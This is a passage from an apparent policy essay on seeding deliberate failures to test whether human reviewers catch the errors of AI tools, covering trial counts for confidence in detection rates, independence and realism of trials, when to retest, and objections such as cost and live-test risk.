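If someone catches the failure in all 29 of 29 trials, the company can be 95% confident that their detection rate is above 90%, because a person who catches only 90% of failures would catch 29 in a row less than 5% of the time. To show a 95% detection rate with the same confidence, the company needs 59 catches in 59 trials.

Fifteen catches in 15 trials show only that the detection rate is at least about 82%. The FDA's minimum of 15 participants serves a different purpose. It comes from a study of how many people it takes to find a program's flaws, in which every sample of 15 people found at least 90% of the known problems. A vendor that tests 15 radiologists once each may discover most of what confuses them about its screen, but it can't claim that radiologists catch 90% of the tool's errors.

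The company doesn't have to insist on a perfect score. It can allow a few misses if it runs more trials, and decides on the numbers beforehand:

| Detection rate to show with 95% confidence | Trials if no misses | Trials if one miss | Trials if two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

Good operators will often fail a test that allows no misses. Someone who catches 95% of failures has only a 23% chance of catching 29 out of 29. A failed test therefore shows only that the company hasn't demonstrated a detection rate above 90%, not that her rate is below it. The invoice company's result is less ambiguous. The arrangement stopped 48 of 60 payments, so the company can claim with 95% confidence that it stops at least 70% of them, well short of its target.

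These figures are valid only if the trials are independent and representative. Trials aren't independent if one result makes another more likely, for instance because the same tired person produced both. Suppose three clerks do 20 trials each, and the correlation between results from the same clerk is 0.1. A common rule of thumb divides the number of trials by 1 + (20 − 1) × 0.1, or 2.9, so the 60 trials provide about as much information as 21 independent ones. Even a perfect score would show only that the detection rate is at least about 87%. Testing more people with fewer trials each would give stronger evidence for the same effort.

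Trials aren't representative if the seeded failures are easier to catch than real ones, and running more trials doesn't fix this. If the tester's forgeries are full of spelling mistakes, a clerk could catch 299 out of 299 and still miss a well-made one.

The frequency of seeded failures also matters, because people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. The invoice company sent one forgery for every five genuine changes. Real forgeries might arrive only a few times a year, and the clerk would probably miss a larger share of them at that rate. Sending one forgery a week would be more realistic, but 60 trials would then take more than a year, and the agent's software might change several times before the test ended. Whichever rate the company chooses, it should report that rate along with the result.

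### When to test again

Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often organisations should repeat a test, and whether new software or new staff should prompt one. The older methods offer some guidance. The NRC expects a new validation when a change to a plant alters what operators do, makes their tasks more demanding, or affects the displays and procedures in ways that might make operators perform worse. A minor change may not need one. The FDA lets a manufacturer retest only the parts of the device's use that a change affects. Besides the yearly check, trading firms have to test again after a substantial change to their systems or to how they connect to a trading venue.

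At the invoice company, several events should prompt a new test:

- the vendor changes the model or the clerk's screen;
- the bank introduces instant payments;
- the number of changed accounts rises above the 15 a day that the clerk can handle;
- a new clerk takes over;
- a real forgery gets through.

For the hospital, a new scanner belongs on the list, even though it probably wouldn't trigger a new conformity assessment.

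A fixed date is also useful because providers often don't announce changes to their models. The company doesn't have to repeat all 60 trials each time. A test with five forgeries will usually reveal a collapse in detection, because a clerk whose detection rate has fallen to 50% has only about a 3% chance of catching all five. The same test wouldn't reliably reveal a smaller decline, since a clerk with an 80% detection rate would still catch all five about a third of the time.

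### Objections to these tests

Testing takes time, especially when failures are rare. In the earlier example, the hospital's tool misses ten bleeds in every 1,000 scans. If the simulated shifts contained missed bleeds at that rate, radiologists would have to read 2,900 scans to see 29, which would take 145 hours at three minutes per scan. If one scan in ten contained a missed bleed, they would need 290 scans and less than 15 hours. But they would then see such failures ten times as often as usual and would probably be more alert.

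Small organisations will find even 15 hours of specialists' time hard to spare, and Langer, Lazar and Baum worry that uncertainty about compliance could deter small businesses from using AI. Vendors could help by supplying a set of realistic failures and the software to run them, so each customer only has to provide staff. A full test makes little sense for a tool that can't do serious harm. But for one that reorders urgent scans, 15 hours of specialists' time costs little compared with what hospitals spend on buying and installing the tool, and it is no more than the two working days an auditor might spend on the paperwork.

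The NRC warns that people may try harder in a test because they are being watched, or may give the results they think the testers want. It tells companies to record the limits of their tests, such as not reproducing the conflict between productivity and safety that operators face in real work. For example, a radiologist in a simulator has no waiting patients and no manager asking about the backlog.

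Hiding failures in ordinary work mostly avoids this problem. Airport screeners know that false threats exist, but they must still treat each bag as if the threat might be real. If such tests make people more careful all year, the company benefits. That benefit depends on how the company uses the results. If it punishes clerks for each miss, they may warn one another about the latest forgery or hold every payment to be safe. The EDPS sensibly recommends that organisations respond to failures by looking for causes in the system instead of scapegoats.

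A more serious limitation is that testers can seed only failures they have thought of. Before the new scanner arrived, the hospital might have tested its radiologists on unusual bleeds and never considered a change of equipment. A high detection rate is therefore weak evidence that reviewers would catch a new kind of failure. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's tests of its own monitors.

Organisations can reduce the problem by asking outsiders to invent some of the failures and by adding new ones after every incident, much as airports refresh their libraries. They can also test responses that would help whatever had gone wrong. A company that can halt its agent within a minute, reverse the day's payments and carry on by hand is better prepared for an unforeseen failure than one that has practised only with forged notices. These responses still depend on somebody noticing that something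 is wrong, and nobody can reliably estimate how often that would happen.

A live test can do harm. AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, because a deliberate error in a working system could lead to a real one. The EDPS accepts regularly injecting deliberate errors if this doesn't hinder the operators or affect members of the public. The better approach depends on what happens if nobody catches the planted error. A missed forgery sends the company's money to its own account, but a missed insulin error could kill a patient.

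Even a harmless seeded failure can take 20 minutes of a clerk's time away from real notices, so the company should limit how many it uses, as airports do. It should also keep a list of every active seeded failure and make one person responsible for withdrawing any that nobody catches. Staff need a firm rule never to ignore a warning because they think it is a test, since sooner or later a forged notice will not be a test.
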